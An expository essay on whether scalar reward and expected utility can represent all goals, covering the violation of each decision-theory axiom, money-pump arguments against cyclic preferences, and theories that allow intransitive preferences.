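Independence rules out goals that evaluate a lottery by something other than an average over its outcomes. The choices in Allais's example violate independence, and so do some forms of risk aversion. Suppose a trainer scores each policy by its average return minus three times the variance, a measure of how widely returns spread around the average. A certain return of 1 scores 1, and a certain return of 0 scores 0. A coin flip between 1 and 0 has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.25. The trainer therefore prefers a certain 0 to the coin flip, despite preferring 1 to 0. This violates independence, because the coin flip only replaces half of the chance of 0 with a better return.

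Bowling and colleagues show that limits on average outcomes can also violate independence. Suppose the office robot must collect as many cans as possible but can average no more than half a rescue a day. One plan brings in 4 cans a day with no rescues, and another brings in 10 but always needs one rescue. The robot prefers the 4-can plan because the other exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip each morning decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays on its charger. The averages become 2 cans with no rescues and 5 cans with half a rescue. Both are within the limit, so the robot now prefers the 10-can plan. This reversal violates independence because the coin flip mixed the same idle day into both plans.

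Neither goal involves a cycle, because the variance rule gives each policy one number, and the rescue rule ranks every policy within the limit above every policy that breaks it and orders the permitted ones by number of cans. A trainer can pursue such goals with methods that work on the whole distribution of returns or handle the limit directly, but not by adding up one scalar reward.

### Temporal indifference and memory

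Under temporal indifference, the past can't change which of two futures is better. Because γ(t) is never negative, a transition can shrink or cancel the preference between the futures that follow it, but can't reverse it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* earlier proposed a closely related axiom called memorylessness.

Some simple tasks break this rule. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment with two states and two actions, in which the agent should take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. A Markov reward that made both of these policies optimal would make both actions optimal in both states, so the two policies that repeat the same action would also be optimal. The paper also gives the example of a robot on a grid that may choose any direction but must then keep moving in it.

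"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" tests how common it is for a task to have no Markov reward. The experiments use small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and 200 random tasks for each setting, where each task is a set of acceptable policies. For each task, a linear program either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward. The paper doesn't test cycles, because it defines a task as a set of acceptable policies or as a partial order, and partial orders are transitive by definition.

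Adding memory to the state solves these cases. If the state records which action the agent took first, a Markov reward function can reward the agent for taking the other action next.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find a similar limit for the type of risk aversion that economists usually assume. An agent may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. A utility equal to the square root of the return gives this preference. It satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because the agent maximises expected utility over histories. But in general, no Markov reward on the original states produces it. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards put all possible histories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their returns differ only in their zero and unit. Taking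 the square root keeps the histories in the same order but also changes the relative sizes of the gaps between returns, which a change of zero and unit cannot do.

A square-root utility is difficult to express as a reward because the value of a gamble depends on how much the agent already has. Going from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the utility, but going from 1 to 2 adds only about 0.41. If the state includes the running total (and, with discounting, the time elapsed), the reward can provide exactly these increments. Adding memory to the state doesn't work for the variance penalty, because that goal isn't an average of utilities over histories. Bowling and colleagues attribute the penalty's problem to a violation of temporal indifference, but the penalty also violates independence.

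Skalse and Abate also describe goals that are not preferences over histories, so the axioms don't apply to them. One such goal is that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. Two agents in different environments could have identical histories even though only one of them has a way back. A designer who knows the environment can identify the states that have a way back and reward the agent for staying among them, but no single reward does this in every environment.

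### Transitivity and cycles

The table shows an example of a preference that each axiom rules out and a way to represent that preference. Only the last method allows cyclic preferences.

| Axiom | Example of an excluded goal | What can represent it | Does this allow cycles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Never accept any extra chance of disaster for more reward | A vector of rewards, compared in dictionary order | No |
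| Completeness | No preference between a walk and breakfast, with or without a biscuit | Several utility functions that must all agree | No |
| Independence | Maximise average return minus three times the variance | One score for each lottery as a whole | No |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Take a different action in each of two states | A reward that depends on history, or a state that includes memory | No |
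| Transitivity | Rock over scissors, scissors over paper, paper over rock | A number for each pair of options (two-argument utility) | Yes |

People who say that scalar reward is not enough may therefore mean different problems, and solving one may not help with another. The best-known exchange on the subject is about a separate question, how intelligence arises.

### "Reward is enough" and the reply

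*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that tries only to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff so that other animals don't steal them. Even a reward of 1 for each round pebble could lead an agent to study the tides, persuade people to help and set up a company to collect pebbles. The paper's main evidence comes from games. AlphaZero, which received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, discovered new openings in Go and learned to balance attack and defence without a separate goal for each skill.

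"Reward is enough" warns against confusing its claim with the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can express every goal. The paper's claim is about which abilities an agent develops in pursuing any one reward, so a cyclic preference is not a counterexample to it. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could become highly intelligent even though no reward expresses a preference for rock over scissors, scissors over paper and paper over rock.

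Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising a scalar can produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation. They argue that intelligent agents usually have several conflicting objectives, and that a vector reward with one entry for each objective describes them better. Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighting misses some good compromises. Suppose three plans yield 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two objectives. For any weights that add up to one, at least one of the lopsided plans scores 5 or more, while the balanced plan scores 4. An agent that needs some of each every time should choose the balanced plan, but no weighting will lead it to. (If only averages matter, it can do better by alternating between the lopsided plans, which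 gives it 5 of each.)

Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic preferences, which violate the continuity assumption. Their other arguments are less about what a scalar can express, and could be right even if a scalar could express every goal. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when its priorities change, while one that has seen only a combined score has little information to help it adapt. Animals need to respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours, and separate biological systems deal with the two. Vamplew and colleagues also think that building a general AI to maximise a single number would make unsafe or unethical behaviour more likely.

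Vamplew and colleagues rightly consider vector reward more general than scalar reward, because a scalar is a vector with one entry, but that generality doesn't extend to cyclic preferences. Their agent uses the vector to maximise some measure of utility, and if that measure gives each policy a single number, the policies can be ranked without a cycle. Comparing vectors in dictionary order doesn't allow a cycle either, because the proof that no score can reproduce one also covers this ordering. Preferring whichever option is higher in most entries does reproduce the cycle, but then none of the three options is best, so the agent has nothing to maximise.

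## The case that cyclic preferences are irrational

If no rational agent has cyclic preferences, it doesn't matter that scalar reward and expected utility can't represent them. The main argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent following its own preferences to pay for something it could have kept for free.

### The dean and the three contracts

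Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a story set in 1955. A dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). He also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank costs her only a little salary. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The dean hints that he could replace A with C, and she pays him $20 to do it. She pays another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean is hinting at a swap for C again.

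Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the original version of the money-pump argument in 1955 and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey. Levy (2014) recounts in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that their victim is a Mr. S., who is choosing between posts. Gustafsson thinks they may have meant only that Mr. S. would regret whichever post he chose, since he would always prefer another, and suspects that they weren't making a point about exploitation.

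A dealer can do the same to the collector of rock, scissors and paper cards, who prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. She starts with the rock card (A). The dealer offers her paper for rock, then scissors for paper, and finally the rock card back for scissors and one cent. The last trade would leave her with A−, the rock card and one cent less than she started with. If she still prefers A− to scissors, she accepts all three offers and ends with A−, when she could have kept A. One payment is enough for the argument, and the amount doesn't matter.

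As it stands, the argument is weak because the candidate and the collector don't know which offers are coming. People often lose money to someone better informed, and that doesn't make them irrational. Gustafsson therefore sets a stricter test, in which the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance and still end up paying.

### Foresight

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who sees where the trades lead will stop trading. Backward induction is the usual way to make this precise. The agent works out what it would choose at the last decision, uses that to predict the result of the previous decision, and so on back to the first.

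At the third offer, the collector would trade scissors for A−, which is rock minus a cent. So accepting scissors at the second offer means ending with A−, while refusing means keeping paper. She prefers paper to rock, and presumably to rock minus a cent, so she would refuse. At the first offer, then, she is choosing between ending with paper and keeping rock. She takes the paper and stops there, having paid nothing for a card she prefers to the one she started with.

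In the standard pump, the collector protects herself by predicting her own later choices. Looking ahead only to pick a goal isn't enough. Suppose she decides that scissors would be a good card to end up with and makes the first two trades to get it. When the third offer comes, she can no longer have rock for free, and she prefers A− to scissors, so she pays after all.

By the 1990s several philosophers thought that agents with foresight could avoid the money pump. Wlodek Rabinowicz agreed until 1997, when he found a version that works on agents who use backward induction. In his paper *Money Pump with Foresight*, the dealer is persistent and repeats any offer the collector refuses. The dealer makes three offers in all, and each depends on the card she is holding. For rock he offers paper, for paper he offers scissors, and for scissors and a cent he offers rock.

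She would accept the third offer whatever card she held, because it is the last one and she prefers the new card. If she took the first offer, she holds paper when the second comes. Accepting then leads to scissors and finally A−, while refusing leads to scissors, because she would trade her paper at the third offer. She prefers A− to scissors, so she accepts. If she refused the first offer, she still holds rock when the second comes. Accepting then leads to paper and finally scissors, while refusing leads to paper. She prefers scissors to paper, so she accepts here too. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to A− and refusing it leads to scissors, so she accepts. She goes all the way round the cycle and pays, knowing from the start that she will. Rabinowicz proves that the same happens with any number of options and rounds, as long as the payments never reverse her preferences.

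By backward induction, the collector should accept this pump's first offer, so by her own standards she could refuse it only by mistake. Yet the calculation assumes that after such a mistake she would choose rationally and trust herself to keep doing so. Gustafsson shows that the pump can fail without this trust. Suppose the collector predicts that if she accepted the first offer she would blunder later and end up with paper, but if she refused it she would end up with scissors. She prefers scissors, so she refuses. Accepting is now the mistake, and she expects to blunder only after making it, so her reasoning is consistent.

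Rabinowicz suggests that in a short pump the agent could dismiss an earlier lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, objects that some agents have little confidence in their own rationality to begin with, and that one branch of the pump is reached only after two lapses in a row.

### Paying at the first offer

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a pump that avoids this problem. The collector starts with the rock card, and the dealer makes her up to three offers, one at a time. If she accepts one, there are no more offers.

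At the first turning he offers her A−, which means she would give him a cent and keep her rock card. At the second he offers scissors for her rock card, and at the third he offers paper for it. If she refuses all three offers, she reaches the end of the path with her rock card and her cent.

We work backward from the last offer. At the third offer, she chooses between paper and rock, and she would take paper. At the second, she can take scissors or decline and end up with paper, so she would take scissors. At the first, she can therefore take A−, which is rock minus a cent, or decline and end up with scissors. She prefers A−, so she pays the dealer a cent for the card she already owns. If she had refused every offer, she would have kept both the card and the cent.

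Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the dealings. The argument therefore has to assume only that the collector is rational, and trusts herself to be, at points she can reach without making a mistake. It no longer has to assume that she would trust herself to be rational after making one.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose she could rationally refuse the first two offers. She would then still be rational at the third turning and would take paper. But she could have foreseen this at the second turning, and she prefers scissors to paper, so refusing scissors was a mistake. Now suppose she could rationally refuse the first offer. She would still be rational at the second turning and, by the previous step, would take scissors there. But she could have foreseen this at the first turning, and she prefers A− to scissors, so refusing the first offer was also a mistake. The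 only rational choice is therefore to pay.

The same design works on a cycle of any length, with one offer for each option. It can also take much more than a cent from the collector. Suppose she would still prefer a card to its neighbour in the cycle if it cost one cent more, however much she has already agreed to pay. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then add earlier offers that go repeatedly round the cycle, each one cent more expensive than the offer that follows it. After they add about a hundred million offers, the first is her own rock card for $1,000,000.02, and backward induction implies that she should accept it.

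One might reply that the collector does nothing wrong in her first choice. She can't make her later self refuse paper, so A− is the best result she can get. Gustafsson agrees that her choice is sensible given her preferences, but says he is criticising the preferences themselves. She can't rely on herself to keep the rock card because her preferences are cyclic.

Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule to protect such agents: where possible, they should avoid any option that may lead to a result they wouldn't have chosen if all the results had been available together. Nobody would choose A− when A was also available, so the rule tells the collector not to take the first turning. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still applies to her, and he adds a pump that the rule doesn't stop. The collector holds a ticket that gives her an equal chance of winning the rock, scissors or paper card.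 Whichever she wins, the dealer will offer to swap it for the one she prefers to it, for two cents. She knows that she would accept. After the swap she would still have an equal chance of each card, but she would certainly be two cents poorer. The dealer now offers not to propose the swap if she pays one cent, and she pays. Ahmed's rule can't help, because it forbids only what the agent can avoid, and nothing she does now can get her the result she would have chosen from the full list, which is the ticket with no payment.

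### Three cards at once

Dougherty's argument also doesn't require the agent to trust her later rationality, but it does this differently, by replacing backward induction with dominance, the principle that an agent should take an option that is better for her whatever else happens. His agent, Jones, has cyclic preferences among three flavours of ice cream and owns a pint of each. In the card example, the collector now owns one rock, one scissors and one paper, and the dealer offers her three separate deals. In the first she trades a rock card and a cent for a paper card, in the second a paper card for a scissors card, and in the third a scissors card for a rock card.

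The table shows what the first deal does to her collection for each way she might respond to the other two.

| Second deal | Third deal | Cards if she takes the first deal and pays a cent | Cards if she refuses the first deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes | Takes | Rock, scissors, paper | Rock, rock, scissors |
| Takes | Refuses | Scissors, scissors, paper | Rock, scissors, scissors |
| Refuses | Takes | Rock, paper, paper | Rock, rock, paper |
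| Refuses | Refuses | Scissors, paper, paper | Rock, scissors, paper |

In every row, taking the deal means she trades a rock card and a cent for a paper card. She prefers that exchange, so she takes the deal without having to predict what she will do next. The same reasoning applies to the second and third deals, so she takes all three and ends up with one card of each kind, as she began, and a cent less. She can foresee this, but that gives her no reason to refuse any particular deal.

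Dougherty points out two limits to this argument. First, the collector must have the same preferences between single cards whatever else she owns. The argument therefore doesn't apply to someone whose preferences stop being cyclic once she has two or more cards, or to anyone choosing among things that can't be held together, such as Mr. S.'s three posts. Second, the deals must be causally independent. If refusing the first deal would cause her to refuse the others, she should compare the top left of the table with the bottom right, where she has the same three cards and hasn't paid.

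### A preference worth less than a cent

All these arguments assume that someone who strictly prefers one option to another would give up some small amount to get it. A collector who would never pay anything to swap one card for another can't lose money this way. Gustafsson answers that if she strictly prefers rock to scissors, there must be some amount, perhaps tiny, that she would give up for it. If even the smallest coin is too much, the dealer can ask her to accept a small chance of having to pay that coin.

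To refuse this as well, she would have to rank money absolutely above cards, like the agent in the previous section who puts safety absolutely above return. Her cyclic preferences would then only break ties between options that cost exactly the same. Even then the pump may work, because the dealer can ask for minutes of waiting, or anything else she would rather keep, instead of money. So if she denies the assumption altogether, she must be unwilling to give up anything to satisfy her cyclic preferences.

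### Fishburn's objection

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn thought the money pump begged the question. His *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (1991) surveys models that allow cyclic preferences and defends the idea behind them. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, quote his complaint that the pump "applies transitive thinking" to an intransitive world. They take the transitive thinking to be about money. More money is always better than less, and the argument applies that ordering to a collector whose preferences among the cards, by assumption, have no such order. Fishburn also held that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings. If he is right, a theory that forbids cycles misdescribes these people.

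The complaint has some force against the standard pump. To solve that pump by backward induction, we had to assume that the collector, who prefers paper to rock, also prefers paper to rock minus a cent, which is a small piece of transitive reasoning. The upfront pump doesn't need this assumption. Solving it uses the preferences for paper over rock, scissors over paper, and A− over scissors, and its verdict uses the preference for A over A−. The collector makes each of these comparisons directly, so none has to be derived from the others.

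She might still dispute the verdict by arguing that A− is an improvement on A, since she prefers A− to scissors, scissors to paper, and paper to A. But that argument assumes transitivity, so a defender of cycles can't use it. If only direct comparisons count, the relevant one is between A and A−, and she prefers A.

A better reply on Fishburn's behalf is that every result would have left her open to the same criticism, so there is no reason to single out A−. If she had kept A, she could have had paper, which she prefers. If she had taken paper, she could have had scissors, and if she had taken scissors, she could have had rock. But A− is the same card as A with a payment attached, so it is worse than A in one respect and better in none, whereas scissors and paper each have something in their favor. Gustafsson describes a rule for choosing from a cycle that reflects this difference. It excludes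 an option if some alternative is preferred both to that option and to everything the option is preferred to. A is preferred to A− and also to scissors, the only card that A− is preferred to. The rule therefore excludes A− and permits any of the three cards without a payment.

So Fishburn's objection doesn't defeat the upfront pump. It does show that the argument can't rest on regret alone, because an agent with cyclic preferences has something to regret whatever it does. (Brandl and Brandt also reply that an agent free to choose a lottery over the three options could pick one it likes best and refuse to trade it.)

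### Exploitation and irrationality

Few people will ever meet a dealer like this, and someone with cyclic preferences may never lose money because of them, so the preferences may seem harmless. Richard Pettigrew has objected that an agent may reasonably think such offers too unlikely to worry about, and Derek Parfit has objected that cyclic preferences can have good effects as well as bad ones.

Gustafsson replies that his argument rests on the assumption that there is no "rational luck", not on a prediction of losses. If certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, then they are irrational in every situation. Two collectors with identical preferences are therefore equally rational, even if only one of them meets the dealer. On this view, it doesn't matter that people in experiments soon stop letting themselves be pumped. Gustafsson thinks that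 people who change their preferences to escape the pump have learned that their old preferences were irrational.

Someone who rejects this assumption has to say that the same preferences can be rational in one town and irrational in the next, depending on who trades there. That isn't absurd if "rational" just means "likely to do well", but then cyclic preferences can be defended only where traders are unlikely to exploit them.

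Rabinowicz accepts that the money pump works on agents with foresight, but denies that this alone proves them irrational. He argues that we can assess an attitude by its consequences or by its grounds, and that an attitude with good grounds can have bad consequences. Suppose a woman expects someone to brainwash her into doubting a claim for which she has good evidence. She is right not to lower her confidence now just because she expects to doubt the claim later. Yet a bookmaker who knows all this can offer her a series of bets, each fair by her beliefs at the time, that together guarantee a loss. Her beliefs are exploitable even though they are well grounded, and the same may be true of cyclic preferences if people can have good grounds for them.

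Rabinowicz also compares the agent over time with a married couple. Suppose a wife prefers paper to rock and rock to scissors, and her husband prefers scissors to paper. They own their cards jointly, and either may trade them. The wife pays to swap rock for paper, the husband pays to swap paper for scissors, and the wife pays to swap scissors for rock. The couple has lost money, although neither has cyclic preferences and both know what is happening. They would do better to coordinate, but neither is irrational. Rabinowicz thinks the same may be true of a person's present and future selves.

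The comparison is weaker than it looks, as Rabinowicz partly concedes. The woman in his first example expects her judgement to get worse, while the collector expects her preferences to stay the same. The husband and wife lose money because they want different things. Gustafsson makes this point against Brian Hedden's similar comparison between an agent at different times and the players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people who each pursue their own interests both do worse than if they had cooperated. The players have opposed interests, but the collector wants the same things at every choice and knows what she has done before. If she still can't coordinate with herself, her preferences must be the cause.

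This reply does not refute Rabinowicz's first point. If there were good independent grounds for cyclic preferences, we would have to weigh them against the money-pump argument, and they might outweigh it. But anyone who defends cyclic preferences this way must also accept that, in the million-dollar version, a person can rationally and with full knowledge pay a million dollars for a card she already owns.

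A last objection is that money-pump arguments would also make transitive preferences irrational. Suppose a dealer offers someone with transitive preferences one dollar after another, without end. She can stop at any time and keep the money, but if she never stops, she must return it all and pay a fee. At each step it seems better to accept one more dollar, so her preferences appear to lead her to a loss. Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require her to accept every offer, because if it did, she would foresee the fee and refuse the first dollar. He admits that wherever she stops, she gives up money she could have had. A money-pump argument therefore has to show that an agent pays for what she could have kept without paying, since even agents without cyclic preferences sometimes can't avoid missing a gain.

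### Sticking to a plan

The most promising escape is to make a plan and keep to it. The collector decides at the start to refuse all three offers, does so, and goes home with her rock card and her cent. Edward McClennen developed this policy, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent follows its plan even when it would choose differently without one.

Resolute choice conflicts with what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the assumption that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Under this assumption, the collector may remember every offer she has refused, but those memories give her no reason to prefer one available card to another. Temporal indifference, from the previous section, makes the past irrelevant in a similar way.

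At the third step, the dealer makes a final offer of paper for rock. The collector plans to refuse, but she prefers paper, so it is hard to explain why she would refuse. Gustafsson considers six accounts of what a resolute agent does and rejects them all.

The simplest account is that she acts against her preference. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because her preferences already take in everything she cares about. David Gauthier had argued that following the plan is justified because having it got her a better result than she would have had without it. The collector ends with A by planning, and would have ended with A− without a plan. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it, because at the third turning the alternative to rock is no longer A− but paper, which she likes better.

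McClennen holds that adopting the plan changes the collector's preferences, so that by the third turning she really does prefer rock. She then escapes the pump by giving up her cyclic preferences, in line with the argument's conclusion. On another account, the plan leaves her unable to accept the paper. But people can usually break their plans. If she has some way to bind herself, that is an extra option the original problem didn't include, and the dealer could add a cost that makes it unattractive.

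Two other accounts give the agent a preference for keeping to plans or for not being money-pumped. They avoid the pump by describing the outcomes more finely. Gustafsson objects that such preferences give weight to plans and losses that no longer matter. The last account says that she follows her plan unless she prefers to depart from it, which doesn't help at the third turning because she does prefer to depart from it there.

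Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to resolute choice. He rejects the criticism that following a plan is just another way of removing one's later options, because a resolute agent still faces a real decision at each step. Most people can stick to their plans to some extent, and this ability is useful, but he denies that rationality requires it. A person who can't control her future choices should take that into account now, and may be choosing as well as she can when she pays the dealer.

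A resolute agent also needs a plan worth adopting, which is a problem when none of the three cards is best. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still regard some of the options as worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if it can't. The collector can settle on rock, scissors or paper and keep to that choice if the cycle is benign, but if it is vicious, no plan is justified, so there is none to carry out resolutely. McClennen avoids the problem by assuming that there is always an acceptable option.

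A defender of cycles who wants to avoid the money pump should reject separability, since the other assumptions are harder to give up. Gustafsson's case for separability is strong if a preference is a final judgment about what to choose that already takes everything relevant into account. Someone who thinks that having made a plan is itself a reason to carry it out won't accept this view of preference, and Gustafsson's arguments give them little reason to change their mind.

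But rejecting separability weakens the link between the collector's preferences and her choices. She says that she prefers paper to rock, yet she refuses to trade rock for paper even when nothing else is at stake. To predict her choice between the two, we also need to know her plan and her history. If she plans to keep rock, she behaves at all three decision points exactly like a collector who likes rock best, whose preferences a utility function can represent. Her cyclic preferences have less effect on how she acts as she gets better at planning ahead.

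## The case that cycles can be reasonable, and decision theory without transitivity

Rabinowicz thought cyclic preferences could be rational if an agent had good grounds for them, even though a trader could exploit the agent. Defenders of cycles have looked for such grounds in choices under uncertainty and in long chains of small trade-offs. Fishburn and others have also built a decision theory without transitivity for agents with cyclic preferences.

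### Preferring what will probably turn out better

Suppose the rock, scissors and paper cards are bets on a race between three equally good horses. Each card pays $1, $2 or $3, depending on the winner.

| Card | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (A) | $3 | $1 | $2 |
| Scissors (B) | $2 | $3 | $1 |
| Paper (C) | $1 | $2 | $3 |

The cards' payoffs match the lists of numbers that produced a cycle earlier, under the rule that the option higher in more places wins. An agent that always prefers the card more likely to pay more therefore has the same cycle, A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A, and in each pair the preferred card has a two-in-three chance of paying more. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent among the cards, because each gives equal chances of the same three prizes.

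The rule has some appeal because, whichever two cards are on offer, someone who follows it will probably be glad of her choice afterwards. But it ignores how much is at stake. If she followed it strictly, she would accept a 49 per cent chance of losing her house in exchange for a 51 per cent chance of gaining a cent. The rule is more plausible when outcomes can be ranked but the differences between them can't be measured, or when all that matters is coming out ahead.

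The bets don't have to depend on the same race. In *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017) give an example with three dice that Martin Gardner described in 1970. Die A has one 1 and five 4s, die B has five 3s and one 6, and die C has three 2s and three 5s. All three average 3.5. Die A rolls higher than B with probability 25/36, B rolls higher than C with probability 21/36, and C rolls higher than A with probability 21/36. Someone who always takes whichever of two dice will probably roll higher has cyclic preferences if she has no opponent and is paid whatever her die shows. Picking a die to beat an opponent's doesn't require cyclic preferences, just as playing rock-paper-scissors doesn't.

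The rule can create cycles even when the agent ranks the prizes themselves consistently. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, an agent ranks four prizes from first to fourth and compares three lotteries, A, B and C. Lottery A gives the third prize for certain. Lottery B gives the first prize with a 40 per cent chance and the fourth otherwise. Lottery C gives the second prize with a 60 per cent chance and the fourth otherwise. A gives a better prize than B 60 per cent of the time and a worse one 40 per cent. B gives a better prize than C 40 per cent of the time, a worse one 36 per cent, and the same one 24 per cent. C gives a better prize than A 60 per cent of the time and a worse one 40 per cent. So the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

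### Regret

David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) and a paper by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden from the same year proposed that people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option. In regret theory, an agent prefers X to Y if

P(s₁)ψ(x₁, y₁) + P(s₂)ψ(x₂, y₂) + … > 0

where x₁ and y₁ are what the two options give in state s₁. The number ψ(x, y) is positive if the agent would be glad to have x instead of y, and ψ(y, x) is its negative. Regret theorists usually assume that large gaps matter disproportionately, so that missing out on $2 feels more than twice as bad as missing out on $1.

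In the horse race, rock pays $1 more than scissors in two states and $2 less in the third. If a $1 gap counts as 1, the agent's preferences depend on how much a $2 gap counts.

| Weight of a $2 gap | Rock compared with scissors | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A |
| 2 | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 | Indifferent among all three |
| 4 | 1 − 4 + 1 = −2 | B ≻ A, C ≻ B, A ≻ C |

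The first row follows the rule of preferring the option that will probably turn out better. Regret produces the last row, where the cycle runs the other way. Fishburn, in *Nontransitive Preferences*, makes the same point with four bets that pay between $7,000 and $10,000. Each bet pays $1,000 more than the next in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth. He expects some people's preferences to cycle in one direction, and the preferences of people who fear severe regret to cycle in the other.

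Regret theory might also explain preference reversals, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. Suppose someone chooses a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but values the first bet at $4 and the second at $6. Then she prefers the second bet to $5, $5 to the first bet, and the first bet to the second. Psychologists often attribute such reversals to the difference between choosing and pricing. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Preference Reversal*, consider instead that people may have "consistent, but nontransitive, preferences", and show that regret theory predicts cycles of this kind.

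Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) prove in *Transitive regret* that regret-based preferences must be intransitive unless they conform to expected utility. So how well regret theory defends cycles depends on whether regret is a good reason for a choice. It seems to be one for a person who will learn what the other card would have paid and feel bad about it. But then one could say, with Broome, that $1 with regret and $1 without it are different outcomes.

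### Chains of small trade-offs

The philosopher Warren Quinn gave an example in 1990 that involves no uncertainty. A man wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may turn the device up one setting for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Every step seems worth taking, since he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. Yet the top setting is so painful that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0. He prefers each setting to the one below it, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. The example resembles the thousand cups of coffee, except that the money turns each indifference into a strict preference.

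Critics reply that some of the steps must be worse than they feel. Suppose the pain at the top setting is twice as bad as $10 million is good. If pain adds up across the steps, the average step does twice as much harm as good, so at least one step must do more harm than good. He may also be able to detect the difference between adjacent settings indirectly. If he can tell setting 501 from setting 450 but can't tell 500 from 450, then 500 and 501 don't feel exactly alike, even though he can't distinguish them side by side.

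A defender of the man's preferences can answer that only felt pain matters to him, and that a difference he can't feel is no reason to refuse $10,000. This is hard to accept for every step, because the steps alone produce the pain he feels at the highest setting. Quinn concluded that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, which is a form of resolute choice.

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin built chains of experiences in which each differs noticeably from the next. A year of torture seems better than a slightly milder pain that lasts a hundred times as long. That pain seems better than one that is slightly milder again and lasts a hundred times longer still. The chain eventually reaches an itch that lasts for an enormous time. But many people think that no itch, however long, is as bad as a year of torture. So the last experience seems better than the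 first, even though each seems better than the next. Rachels and Temkin conclude that "better than" isn't transitive. If they are right, an agent that always preferred the better of two options would have cyclic preferences, and would be correct to have them.

Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve replied in 2003 that the argument resembles Zeno's paradox, in which a runner covers ever shorter distances and seems never to arrive. A simple score shows how this works. Let a pain of intensity i that lasts t years have a badness of

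i × t/(t + 1)

A year of torture at intensity 100 then has a badness of 50. However long a pain lasts, its badness stays below its intensity, so some slightly milder and much longer pain is always worse. But no pain with an intensity of 50 or less can be as bad as the torture. The chain can go on forever without reaching an itch, because the reductions in intensity get smaller and smaller. So it can be true, without any cycle, that every pain has a milder, longer pain that is worse and that no itch is as bad as torture.

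To avoid this reply, Rachels and Temkin need reductions big enough to reach the itch in a finite number of steps. Under any single score, one of those steps must then be a mistake. With the score above, lowering the intensity from 55 to 45 makes the pain better than the torture however long the pain lasts. But this step looks no different from the others. Defenders of transitivity compare the sequence to removing grains from a heap of sand, where no particular grain seems to matter but the heap still disappears. I think this comparison weakens the argument for cycles without refuting it. The judgements about each step are plausible, but they concern lengths of time that nobody can imagine, and it isn't clear that we should trust them more than transitivity.

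### A number for each pair

The function ψ in regret theory gives a number to a pair of outcomes, and Fishburn built a general theory on this idea in 1982. A two-argument utility φ assigns a number to each pair of lotteries, and the agent prefers p to q exactly when φ(p, q) > 0. The theory's name, skew-symmetric bilinear utility, describes two conditions on φ. Skew-symmetry means that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), so swapping the options only changes the sign. Bilinearity means that the number for two lotteries is an average over their possible outcomes:

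φ(p, q) = the sum of p(x)q(y)φ(x, y) over all outcomes x and y

To compare two lotteries, we draw an outcome from each independently and take the average of φ, the strength of preference between the two draws. For lotteries over rock (A), scissors (B) and paper (C), the three numbers φ(A, B), φ(B, C) and φ(C, A) determine every comparison.

Expected utility is the special case in which φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q). The values of φ around any loop then sum to zero, as the log-odds do in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that φ(A, B) = 3, φ(B, C) = 2 and φ(C, A) = 1. These values sum to 6, so no utility function u can produce them, but they form a valid two-argument utility.

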